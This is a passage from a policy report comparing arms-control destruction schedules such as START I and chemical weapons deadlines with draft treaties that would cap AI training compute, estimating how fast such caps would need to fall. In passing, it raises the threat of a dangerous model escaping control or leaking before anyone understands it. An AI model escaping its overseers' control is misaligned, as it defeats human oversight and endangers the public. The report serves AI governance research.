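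South Korea and India used their extensions and finished before the new deadlines. Albania, which had the smallest stock, broke the rules. It told the OPCW two days before its deadline that it would be late, and it never formally asked for more time. Its incinerator had reportedly burned out. These details, apart from the Russian and US completion dates, come from *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014).

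By the end of 2010 Russia had destroyed 49 percent of its chemical weapons, only slightly more than the original schedule required by April 2004. A year later, the OPCW put Russia at 60 percent and the United States at 90. Libya, at 54 percent, had been delayed by a broken heating unit, sanctions and civil war. All three were clearly going to miss the last date the treaty allowed.

The convention lets the Conference restrict or suspend a country's rights under the treaty if it ignores a formal request to put things right. The OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of 41 governments, considered this unworkable, and the Conference chose a milder response. OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) records the Conference's decision that the three countries should finish "in the shortest time possible" and set their own completion dates. They had to report progress at every regular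 Council session, submit to an annual review, and invite delegations to visit their destruction plants. They also had to keep paying for destruction and for the inspections.

None of this was a penalty in the ordinary sense. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections* points out that the decision did not declare the late countries in violation. The decision noted instead that the delays had nothing to do with their commitment to destroy the weapons. Iran objected that this was a clear case of non-compliance, and that the Conference should have reported it to the United Nations and given the three countries a strict time limit. Iran's point about the time limit has some force, since Russia finished more than five years after the final deadline and the United States more than eleven.

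In Deng and Conitzer's game, a player that sees the other miss a step stops disarming at once. With chemical weapons, the United States kept destroying its stockpile while Russia lagged far behind, and Russia kept going while the United States took years to destroy its last tenth. One likely reason is that inspectors could see the remaining weapons in storage and watch the destruction, so neither government had to guess whether the other was late or cheating. The game has no such distinction, because its players can always take the next step and miss one only by choice. Another possible reason is that neither country still relied on chemical weapons for its security, so the other's delay posed little threat.

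The missed interim deadlines provided early warning. Other governments knew more than a decade before 2012 that Russia was in trouble, and Western countries helped pay for its destruction programme. The percentages were less useful for predicting when destruction would finish. At the end of 2011, Russia had 40 percent left to destroy and the United States had 10 percent, yet Russia finished in under six years and the United States took more than eleven. Because the percentages gave every ton equal weight, a country could be well ahead of schedule with its most difficult work still to come.

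## Who has proposed a compute cap that falls over time?

Two draft treaties, one from 2023 and one from 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and let an international body change that limit. Unlike START I, which set deadlines and limits for warheads in advance, neither draft sets when the cap should fall or by how much. Both leave reductions to later decisions, and they differ on who would make them.

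### The first proposals

In March 2023, TIME magazine published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone, including governments and militaries, may use to train an AI system. He wanted governments to "move it downward over the coming years" to compensate for more efficient training algorithms. He didn't give a starting number or a rate of decline.

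In November 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a specific limit in a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules, such as risk assessments and outside audits. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so on its face it would also outlaw existing models above the threshold.

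The parties would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the higher number. The draft recognizes that dangerous AI will need less computing power over time because of better algorithms and other improvements, such as new prompting methods. But it has no formula for lowering the cap in response, and it does not specify what majority could adopt a lower cap. The parties would also negotiate to create an agency that would take over adjusting both numbers. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level and superhuman AI safely.

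An open letter supporting an AI treaty also calls for international compute thresholds, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its main demand is therefore a freeze at one level, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a decline. PauseAI thinks individual countries should start at once, but it expects a long pause to need a global agreement because countries and companies will not give up their competitive advantage alone.

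### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from Yudkowsky's institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone can do it safely. They expect this could take decades.

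The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without binding anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The draft has different rules for training runs of different sizes.

| Training run | Rule |
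|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance; US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Unlike the 2023 draft, this one lets people keep using models that were above the line before the agreement began. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 of these models. Developers had already published the parameters of many, so no government could recall them. The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is meant to stop anyone from building much stronger models from them.

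The definitions do not specify whether several rounds of further training on one model count together. A developer could try to split a large run into pieces of just under 10²³ FLOP each. Inspectors would see every piece above 10²² FLOP and could refuse approval, but an explicit rule for adding up the compute of all the pieces would be safer.

The two drafts also measure FLOP differently, although both set the cap at 10²⁴. AI chips can calculate with numbers of different precision, and less precise calculations are faster. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Read literally, that definition would exclude training at lower precision, which developers usually use for large models. Scher and colleagues count the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower the count by changing precision.

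### Why 10²⁴ and 10²²?

The MIRI team chose to cap training compute because developers can estimate a model's training FLOP before they start. The team would have preferred to cap capabilities, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one.

Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Researchers have found a regular relationship between training compute and how well a model predicts text it has not seen. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that this does not solve the problem, because people can infer little from a text-prediction score about what the model can do in the world, and because the relationship holds only while algorithms and data stay the same.

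The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It therefore chose a cap well below the compute used to train the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier that August, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the cap. A training run at the cap would have cost around a million dollars.

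MIRI also set the cap low to allow for delay. It assumed that the agreement would take effect one or two years later, when a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model than in 2025. The team still calls its choice a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence within the cap using the methods available when the agreement begins.

The lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, is about a week of computation on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. The draft requires clusters larger than this to be in monitored facilities. A developer with 16 unmonitored chips could pass 10²² FLOP without permission but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

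A higher cap would have been easier to police, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI gave this little weight. Ease of detection matters more for a falling cap, because each reduction bans smaller runs that would be harder to detect.

The right number also depends on the purpose of the cap. MIRI notes that someone worried about job losses might want a cap so low that nobody trains a better model than existing ones. MIRI itself aims only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. It still recommends staying below the existing frontier, because it does not know how far above the frontier the danger begins.

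### Who could lower the cap?

In the 2025 draft, a technical agency would propose changes to the cap, and an Executive Council would oversee the agency. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and either could veto a change.

If waiting would create a security risk, the agency's director-general could change the cap immediately. The new cap would last 30 days and then need the approval of both governments. If either refused, the cap would return to its old level. The article on these powers does not specify whether the director-general could then order the same change again.

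Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as a safeguard because it makes the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure. But it also makes them just as hard to tighten. If training methods improve while the council is deadlocked, the cap weakens without a vote. A government whose developers were ahead in efficient training might prefer that outcome. Under START I, by contrast, the lower ceilings took effect without a further vote.

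An earlier version of the draft, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, handled this differently. Under its Article III, the council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected to two-year terms. The director-general would have the same 30-day emergency power. When the council considered a change, it would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority vote.

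The permanent members would have no veto. With the minimum of ten members present and all of them voting, six votes could change the cap (calculated from the voting rules), even if the United States and China both voted against it. Changing the cap would be easier than getting an exemption from it, because Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* requires a two-thirds majority to exempt activities such as medical technology.

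The later draft gives both powers a veto and moves responsibility for exemptions to the director-general, subject to the same veto. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can respond fastest when few governments have to approve a change. They also doubt that major powers would join an agreement that went against their interests. A majority vote could lower the cap over one power's objections, but a power that could be outvoted might never join.

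Either version would give the council some evidence, because the agency could test models trained within the limits to see how much capability a given number of FLOP produces. The agency could then propose a new cap. The 2025 draft also requires a general review conference every three years, which would be slow for a cap that had to keep up with better algorithms.

### Dates for chips but not for the cap

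The 2025 draft has a phased timetable, but it is for finding chips. Under an appendix, authorities would begin monitoring clusters in order of size, measured by how many H100 chips it would take to match each cluster's computing capacity.

| Time after the agreement takes effect | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | more than 10,000 chips |
| Day 10 | more than 1,000 |
| Day 100 | more than 100 |
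| Year 2 | more than 16 |

The largest clusters come first because they could reach the banned level fastest and are the easiest to find. The timetable does not quite fit the treaty text, which gives governments only 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips. Scher and colleagues also warn that a staged process could give governments more chances to hide chips.

The draft contains no such timetable for the cap, probably because it is meant to remove the main reason for lowering it. It bans research that makes AI training more efficient, along with research into more capable AI and better AI chips. If the ban worked perfectly, a given number of FLOP would keep producing the same capability, and the cap could stay where it was. In 2023 Yudkowsky wanted to lower the cap as algorithms improved, but his institute now proposes to stop that improvement.

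The restrictions on research would be difficult to enforce. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that runs above 10²² FLOP used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. They still expect that some progress may occur despite the restrictions, which is why the agency could propose a lower cap.

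The next table compares the proposals by how the cap would change.

| Proposal | Starting cap | How it would change |
|---|---|---|
| *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* | none given | Downward over several years; no mechanism |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yearly review by the parties; later, decision of an agency |
| If Anyone Builds It | 10²⁴ FLOP | Majority of a 15-member council; emergency changes for 30 days |
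| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Agency proposal, with a US and Chinese veto; emergency changes for 30 days |

None of them has set dates for lowering the cap or a formula for calculating the lower numbers. The three with a starting cap leave that for a body to decide.

Neither the 2023 draft treaty nor the 2025 one cites START I or New START for a schedule of reductions. Scher and colleagues do cite START I for other purposes, including its inspections, its exchange of information on where weapons were, and its precedent for setting limits below existing levels. Their other precedent for such limits is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships to be scrapped. They caution that precedents show that such measures are politically possible but don't guarantee that they would work for AI.

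### How the EU can change its threshold

The EU AI Act sets a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which also changes by decision. Under Article 51(3), which Heim and Koessler quote, the European Commission amends the threshold through a delegated act. A delegated act lets the Commission adjust details of a law without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member governments can block it.

The Commission could raise or lower the compute threshold, and Heim and Koessler see reasons for both. Its consultations with companies and researchers may show which reasons have influenced it more. Even a decision to raise the threshold would be weak evidence of the Commission's views on a cap, because a regulator may only want fewer models to examine.

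### Arguments against a cap

Many supporters of compute thresholds do not want a cap. In *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the legal research institute LawAI values thresholds because they pick out expensive models and spare small companies and academics. It wants a threshold only to trigger closer scrutiny, as do Heim and Koessler. The treaty proposed in *New AI safety treaty paper out* also uses its threshold to trigger oversight instead of a ban.

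The disagreement with MIRI is partly about whether a model can be scrutinized in time. A threshold may be enough if developers can test a finished model and contain it if it proves dangerous. But if a dangerous model might escape control or leak before anyone understands it, the decision has to come before training. MIRI's draft uses both approaches. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors can examine a model during training and the agency can order a pause, so the lower threshold acts as the kind of trigger LawAI recommends.

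*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises the more fundamental objection that developers find efficiency improvements almost weekly, some of which add up. Its main example is a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4, then a year old, with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because a model with fewer parameters takes less compute to run, but its developer may have trained it on much more data. The saving in training compute could therefore be far smaller than eighteenfold. The general point still holds, and it applies most strongly to a fixed cap. A falling cap is one answer, but only for a time. Scher and colleagues warn that if methods keep improving, people could eventually train dangerous models on home computers. They are unsure whether anyone could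 monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They conclude that governments have to restrict research as well.

Other critics argue that a pause would hold back safety research. They point out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and worked mostly on theory. The 2025 draft partly addresses this, since researchers could keep studying existing models above the cap and could seek exemptions for safety evaluations. But they would have no stronger models to study, and the critics doubt that safety research can be separated from capabilities research.

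### Political support

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not support their plan. They write that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They also admit that the agreement would give up useful AI and end the United States' technological lead. They add that monitoring could expose secrets and that an authoritarian government could abuse the powers the agreement created.

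Preventing the development of unsafe superintelligence had more support than using a falling compute cap to do it. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A signatory could support that ban without endorsing a compute cap, whether fixed or falling.

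Scher and colleagues therefore sketch a slower, hypothetical route with no dates. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they would set up secure communication channels and notify each other before major training runs. In the third, they would negotiate the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and test ways to verify it. The ban would take effect only in the fourth stage.

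Their assessment of political support dates from 2025. Later statements by governments and AI companies, especially any made in talks between the United States and China, would show whether it still holds.

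## How fast and how often would a compute cap have to fall?

If research into training methods continues, a compute cap would probably have to fall by a factor of about three every year to keep permitted capability from rising, and several estimates imply a factor of ten or more. In 1990 the United States had only 1.8 times as many attributed warheads as START I's final limit allowed. A cap that fell threefold a year would shrink by that factor in about six months (calculated).

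### The rule

Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year. If *g* is 3, developers need a third as much training compute after one year to reach the same capability, and a ninth as much after two. After *t* years the efficiency gain is *g*ᵗ, so effective compute stays constant only if:

cap after *t* years = starting cap ÷ *g*ᵗ

A treaty would lower the cap in steps, and effective compute would grow between them. If negotiators accept growth by a factor of *D* before each step, the interval can last only until *g*ᵗ equals *D*. Solving for *t* gives:

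years between steps = ln *D* ÷ ln *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each step divides the cap by *D*, which brings effective compute back to its original level. If *g* is 3 and *D* is 2, the interval is 0.693 ÷ 1.099 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. The other values below come from the same formulas.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*g*) | Interval if effective compute may double | Interval if it may grow tenfold | Growth in effective compute if the cap stays fixed for 36 months |
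|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 40 months | 8-fold |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 25 months | 27-fold |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 15 months | 216-fold |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 12 months | 1,000-fold |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 10 months | 4,096-fold |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 7 months | 216,000-fold |

START I's first phase lasted 36 months. Effective compute would more than double in that time if efficiency grew by more than 26 percent a year (calculated), and most estimates are far higher. Even with the yearly review in Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, effective compute could triple between meetings if *g* is 3.

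Negotiators would choose *D*. A smaller *D* keeps permitted capability steadier but requires more steps. If *D* is 2 and *g* is 6, the cap would have to fall about 18 times in seven years, whereas START I had three deadlines.

### How fast do training methods improve?

Researchers estimate *g* from past models' release dates, training compute, and scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains why the estimates are so uncertain. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and a benchmark stops being useful once most models get nearly everything right.

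The most widely cited figure, a fall in the compute needed by a factor of about 3 a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors in predicting text to its number of parameters and the amount of training data. They added yearly growth factors so that each parameter and each piece of data counted for more as methods improved. They fitted this equation to language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months.

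That estimate covers only pre-training and ends in 2023. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is false. Epoch AI says that relaxing assumptions like this could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer data and got about 6. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that:

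capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

*k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore rose each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The range runs from 1 to 50, mostly because *k* is so uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated it from only three model families, with four models in each. One family implied a yearly gain of 4 and another implied 20. When they looked at the developers with the most efficient methods instead of those with the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9.

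Their equation also helps show what a given *D* would mean for capability. Doubling effective compute adds 0.12 points, about a fifth of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A 27-fold increase adds 0.55 points, almost the whole gap. So if *g* is 3, a cap fixed for 36 months would let the best permitted model improve by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 (calculated from their average *k* and their scores for the two models).

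The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher of MIRI, who also worked on the institute's draft agreement. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to them. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the lines he judged most reliable was about 60-fold.

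In one comparison of two Chinese models, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on the benchmarks, and took about a tenth of the compute to train. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year (calculated). But the newer model also reasons at length before it answers, so some of the saving in training compute is offset by extra computation each time someone uses it.

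Scher's method is sensitive to individual models. At one score level it gave a rate of 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that level first with a very large amount of compute and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less, although training methods had not improved that much in a week. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed Grok 3 and one of Meta's models for the high result. Scher removed both, and the weighted average fell to 44-fold a year while the median stayed at 16. The critic still considered the method unreliable but agreed that 3-fold a year was too low.

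Scher's own estimate, taking other evidence into account, was about 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate was between 2 and 200. He also forecast that a score that took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach in September 2025 would take about 1.9 × 10²³ a year later. That date has passed, so his estimate could now be checked against training figures for this year's models.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
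|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Progress among the most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, second estimate | Progress among the most efficient developers | 9 | 3–40 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2–200 (Scher's overall view) |
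| Epoch AI | All training, including after pre-training | 10 | 2–50 (80 percent likely) |

The last row is the essay author's best guess after reviewing the other studies, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The five estimates also share much of their data, so they are not independent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three sources that seem to agree on a gain of three- or fourfold a year. Their agreement is weak support for any one number, because the first is an estimate of training compute, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is a calculation from the prices of using models.

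The rate of progress that matters for a cap depends on the level of capability at which models become dangerous. The leading models of 2025 were trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute as a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. Until permitted models catch up with them, developers can copy known methods and learn from the existing models, so the catch-up rate applies. Models trained under a fixed cap would catch up in 10 to 20 months at a rate of 16-fold a year, or in 25 to 50 months at threefold a year (calculated). After that, developers would have no stronger model to copy, and progress would probably be slower.

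### What would happen to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP?

This table applies the first formula to the proposed starting cap, at the dates when START I's three phases ended.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years | Cap reaches 10²² FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 years |
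| 16 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 years |

With a threefold yearly gain, the cap falls by a factor of about 2,200 in seven years. A single A100 chip running at full speed would then reach the cap in 17 days. With a sixfold gain it would take just over three hours, and with a 16-fold gain about 12 seconds. The last two results cast doubt on whether such fast progress could continue for seven years, let alone on runs that small.

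The cap would become hard to enforce well before then. It would drop to 10²² FLOP within about four years at a gain of 3 and within two at a gain of 16. MIRI's draft requires no report below that level, and inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

Errors in the estimate of *g* would also compound. Suppose a treaty lowers the cap tenfold a year, following Epoch AI's best guess. If the true gain is 50-fold a year, effective compute will be 125 times its starting level after three years. If the true gain is twofold, effective compute will have fallen to 1/125 of that level, and the treaty will have banned a lot of harmless work. These two gains are the ends of the essay's 80 percent range, so a schedule fixed years in advance could turn out far too loose or far too strict.

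Even a cap that never fell would slow progress. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold with a fixed one (calculated).

The formulas also leave out growth in the world's supply of chips. If training methods stopped improving, *g* would be 1 and the cap would never have to fall, but a government secretly breaking the treaty could still finish a banned run faster each year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries whose compute doubles every six months. At the start, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader, but after two years it needs only 5.7. After about 19 months in the paper's example, deterring a secret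 advance costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring costs half as much, this happens after about 32 months.

Gan chose many of his inputs to illustrate the argument, so the resulting months are not forecasts. To regain the lost time, the other countries would need to detect violations sooner or slow the growth in chips. A lower cap would not restore it, because a government willing to break the old cap would also ignore the new one.

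### Would a cap slow algorithmic progress?

The calculations so far assume that *g* does not depend on the cap. But a strict cap might slow research by leaving too little compute for experiments, and then the cap would not need to fall as fast.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original research paper to estimate how much compute the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. He then counted how many innovations would have fitted within various limits.

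About half would have survived if researchers could use no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, and about half would have survived a limit of eight H100 chips. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of experiments on one machine with eight older chips, which is 1/25,000 of 10²⁴ FLOP (calculated). Nine of the 36 took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some needed many chips to test.

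These limits were stricter than the caps in the draft treaties. Barnett's limit covers all the compute a researcher or company may use over a period, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on each training run would allow any number of experiments below that size. Under that cap, a developer could also test a new method at the largest permitted scale instead of guessing from small experiments whether it works there.

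The study could understate or overstate how much compute researchers would need to make discoveries under a cap. It counts only published experiments and leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so the discoveries took more compute than it counts. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and look for methods that suit small models. The study also leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as improvements made after pre-training.

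Finding new methods may be starting to require more compute. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, a typical innovation of this kind would take around 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks that limiting researchers' total compute to that level might slow progress, but he concludes that caps alone probably would not slow it dramatically. He recommends combining them with other measures, such as laws.

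A separate finding suggests that smaller runs gain less from new methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations. Most individual changes cut the required compute by less than half, and together the changes cut it by less than a factor of ten. They also found that the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design it replaced, to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder target that took larger runs.

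Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the size of training runs in 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. Most of it came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more as runs get larger. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole gain over about a decade may have been only 20-fold.

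Estimates of *g* come largely from big models. If new methods save less compute in smaller runs, a schedule based on the biggest models would lower the cap too much. In the Transformer example, dividing the cap by 29 when the gain at the permitted scale was only a factor of 8 would make the cap almost four times too low (calculated). Progress might also slow as the cap fell and the permitted runs shrank.

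The evidence for this is still thin. The experiments went no higher than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for modern models depend on extrapolating across several powers of ten. They also didn't test better training data, which may have contributed more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in models and in data between 2019 and 2025. Read naively, their result would credit data with most of the progress in pre-training, though they warn against reading it so simply. MIRI expects that its research restrictions would limit improvements in data only to some extent.

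Barnett's results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, since researchers may need little compute to discover a method but a lot to get its full benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress if more capable AI cannot make up for it. It is therefore unknown how much a cap would slow research, and Barnett's study is a reason not to count on a large effect when setting the first steps.

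A treaty could instead tie the cap to measured progress, but the negotiators would have to agree on a standard of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same newer technique. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63 percent a year over LSTMs but stays at twofold over ordinary Transformers. Two governments using different comparisons could therefore measure the same models correctly and still disagree about whether the cap should fall.

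### What training compute does not measure

A cap on training compute covers only part of what makes a model capable, because refinements after pre-training can add a lot of capability for little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests.

Efficiency gains like these can arrive suddenly, and a fixed timetable could not allow for that. If a new technique made models ten times more efficient overnight, the cap would have to fall immediately to a tenth of its level to keep effective compute constant. With a steady threefold gain each year, the same reduction would be spread over 25 months (calculated).

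Reasoning models also do more computation each time someone uses them, which a limit on training does not count. A user can get better answers from the same model by letting it run longer. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that governments might therefore have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. If reaching a dangerous level took a lot of computation, only large groups of chips could do it, and inspectors might already be watching those.

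Developers could also use the answers of models trained before the cap took effect, which MIRI's draft would leave in use, to train new, smaller models. This technique, called distillation, can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute. The usual count includes only the compute for training the small model, so a distilled model could stay below the cap while benefiting from a much larger run. However, distillation mainly helps small models catch up with the larger ones they are trained from, and Epoch AI notes that it does not by itself push capabilities beyond what larger models have already reached.

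Existing models could also speed up the search for better methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that algorithmic progress is mostly intellectual work, which AI may automate relatively early, and that developers can use a better algorithm in their next training run. If existing models could do this research, *g* might rise after the cap took effect, even if nobody trained larger models.

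Lowering the cap would not remove any of these models. Under START I, a country had to give up any deployed weapons above each new ceiling, but a lower compute cap would apply only to new training runs. A developer could train the largest permitted model the day before a reduction and keep using it, unless the treaty also restricted the use of existing models.

Such restrictions would be much harder to check than the destruction of a missile silo. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few, and that the files for the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. Developers also save many copies during training. Even if a government deleted every copy of a dangerous model, there is no known way for it to prove this to other governments.

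## Which parts of the START schedules could a compute cap use?

A compute cap could use START I's lasting interim ceilings and regular data exchange with few changes. The equal limits and the yearly minimum for heavy missiles would need more adaptation, and fixing every number in the treaty text would work only in part. How well these parts transfer depends largely on what the cap limits. START I reduced a stock of weapons that took years to dismantle. The draft AI treaties limit the size of each training run, so a developer can obey a lower limit by planning a smaller run.

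### Limiting runs and limiting chips

Under START I, a silo counted toward the treaty's limits until its owner dug it out or blew it up. A cap on training runs can drop on a set date because lowering it requires no demolition. A treaty could also limit how many AI chips each country has installed. That limit would be much closer to START I's, since both restrict a stock of equipment.

A limit on hardware determines how quickly a government could finish a training run that exceeds the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. One of them, Miotti's later plan *A Narrow Path*, would ban both runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and computing faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. At that speed, a run would need just over three years to reach the cap (calculated).

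Existing proposals allow far less time for dealing with chips than START I allowed for missiles. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives governments 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, register it and move it into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the largest data centres within days or weeks. Moving chips could take longer, because the receiving sites may need new buildings and power. The draft's appendix allows two years to bring the smallest clusters under monitoring. The only deadline for removing chips altogether applies to a country that leaves the agreement. It must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

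None of these periods comes close to START I's seven-year reduction period, so a chip treaty would have no technical reason to copy it. The treaty might still need phases because companies use the same chips to run existing AI services, and because each government may want to see its rival's first cuts before making more of its own.

### Comparing the features

The verdicts in this table are design judgements, and the reasons follow.

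| Feature of START I | For a ceiling on chips | For a cap on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Interim ceilings that last | Transfers, but has to begin with a freeze | Transfers |
| Equal limits for unequal forces | Transfers badly | Transfers easily |
| Yearly minimum for the most worrying item | Transfers, with a cumulative target | Does not transfer |
| Regular data exchange | Transfers, at shorter intervals | Transfers as advance notice of runs |
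| Numbers fixed in the treaty | Transfers | Works only as a default |

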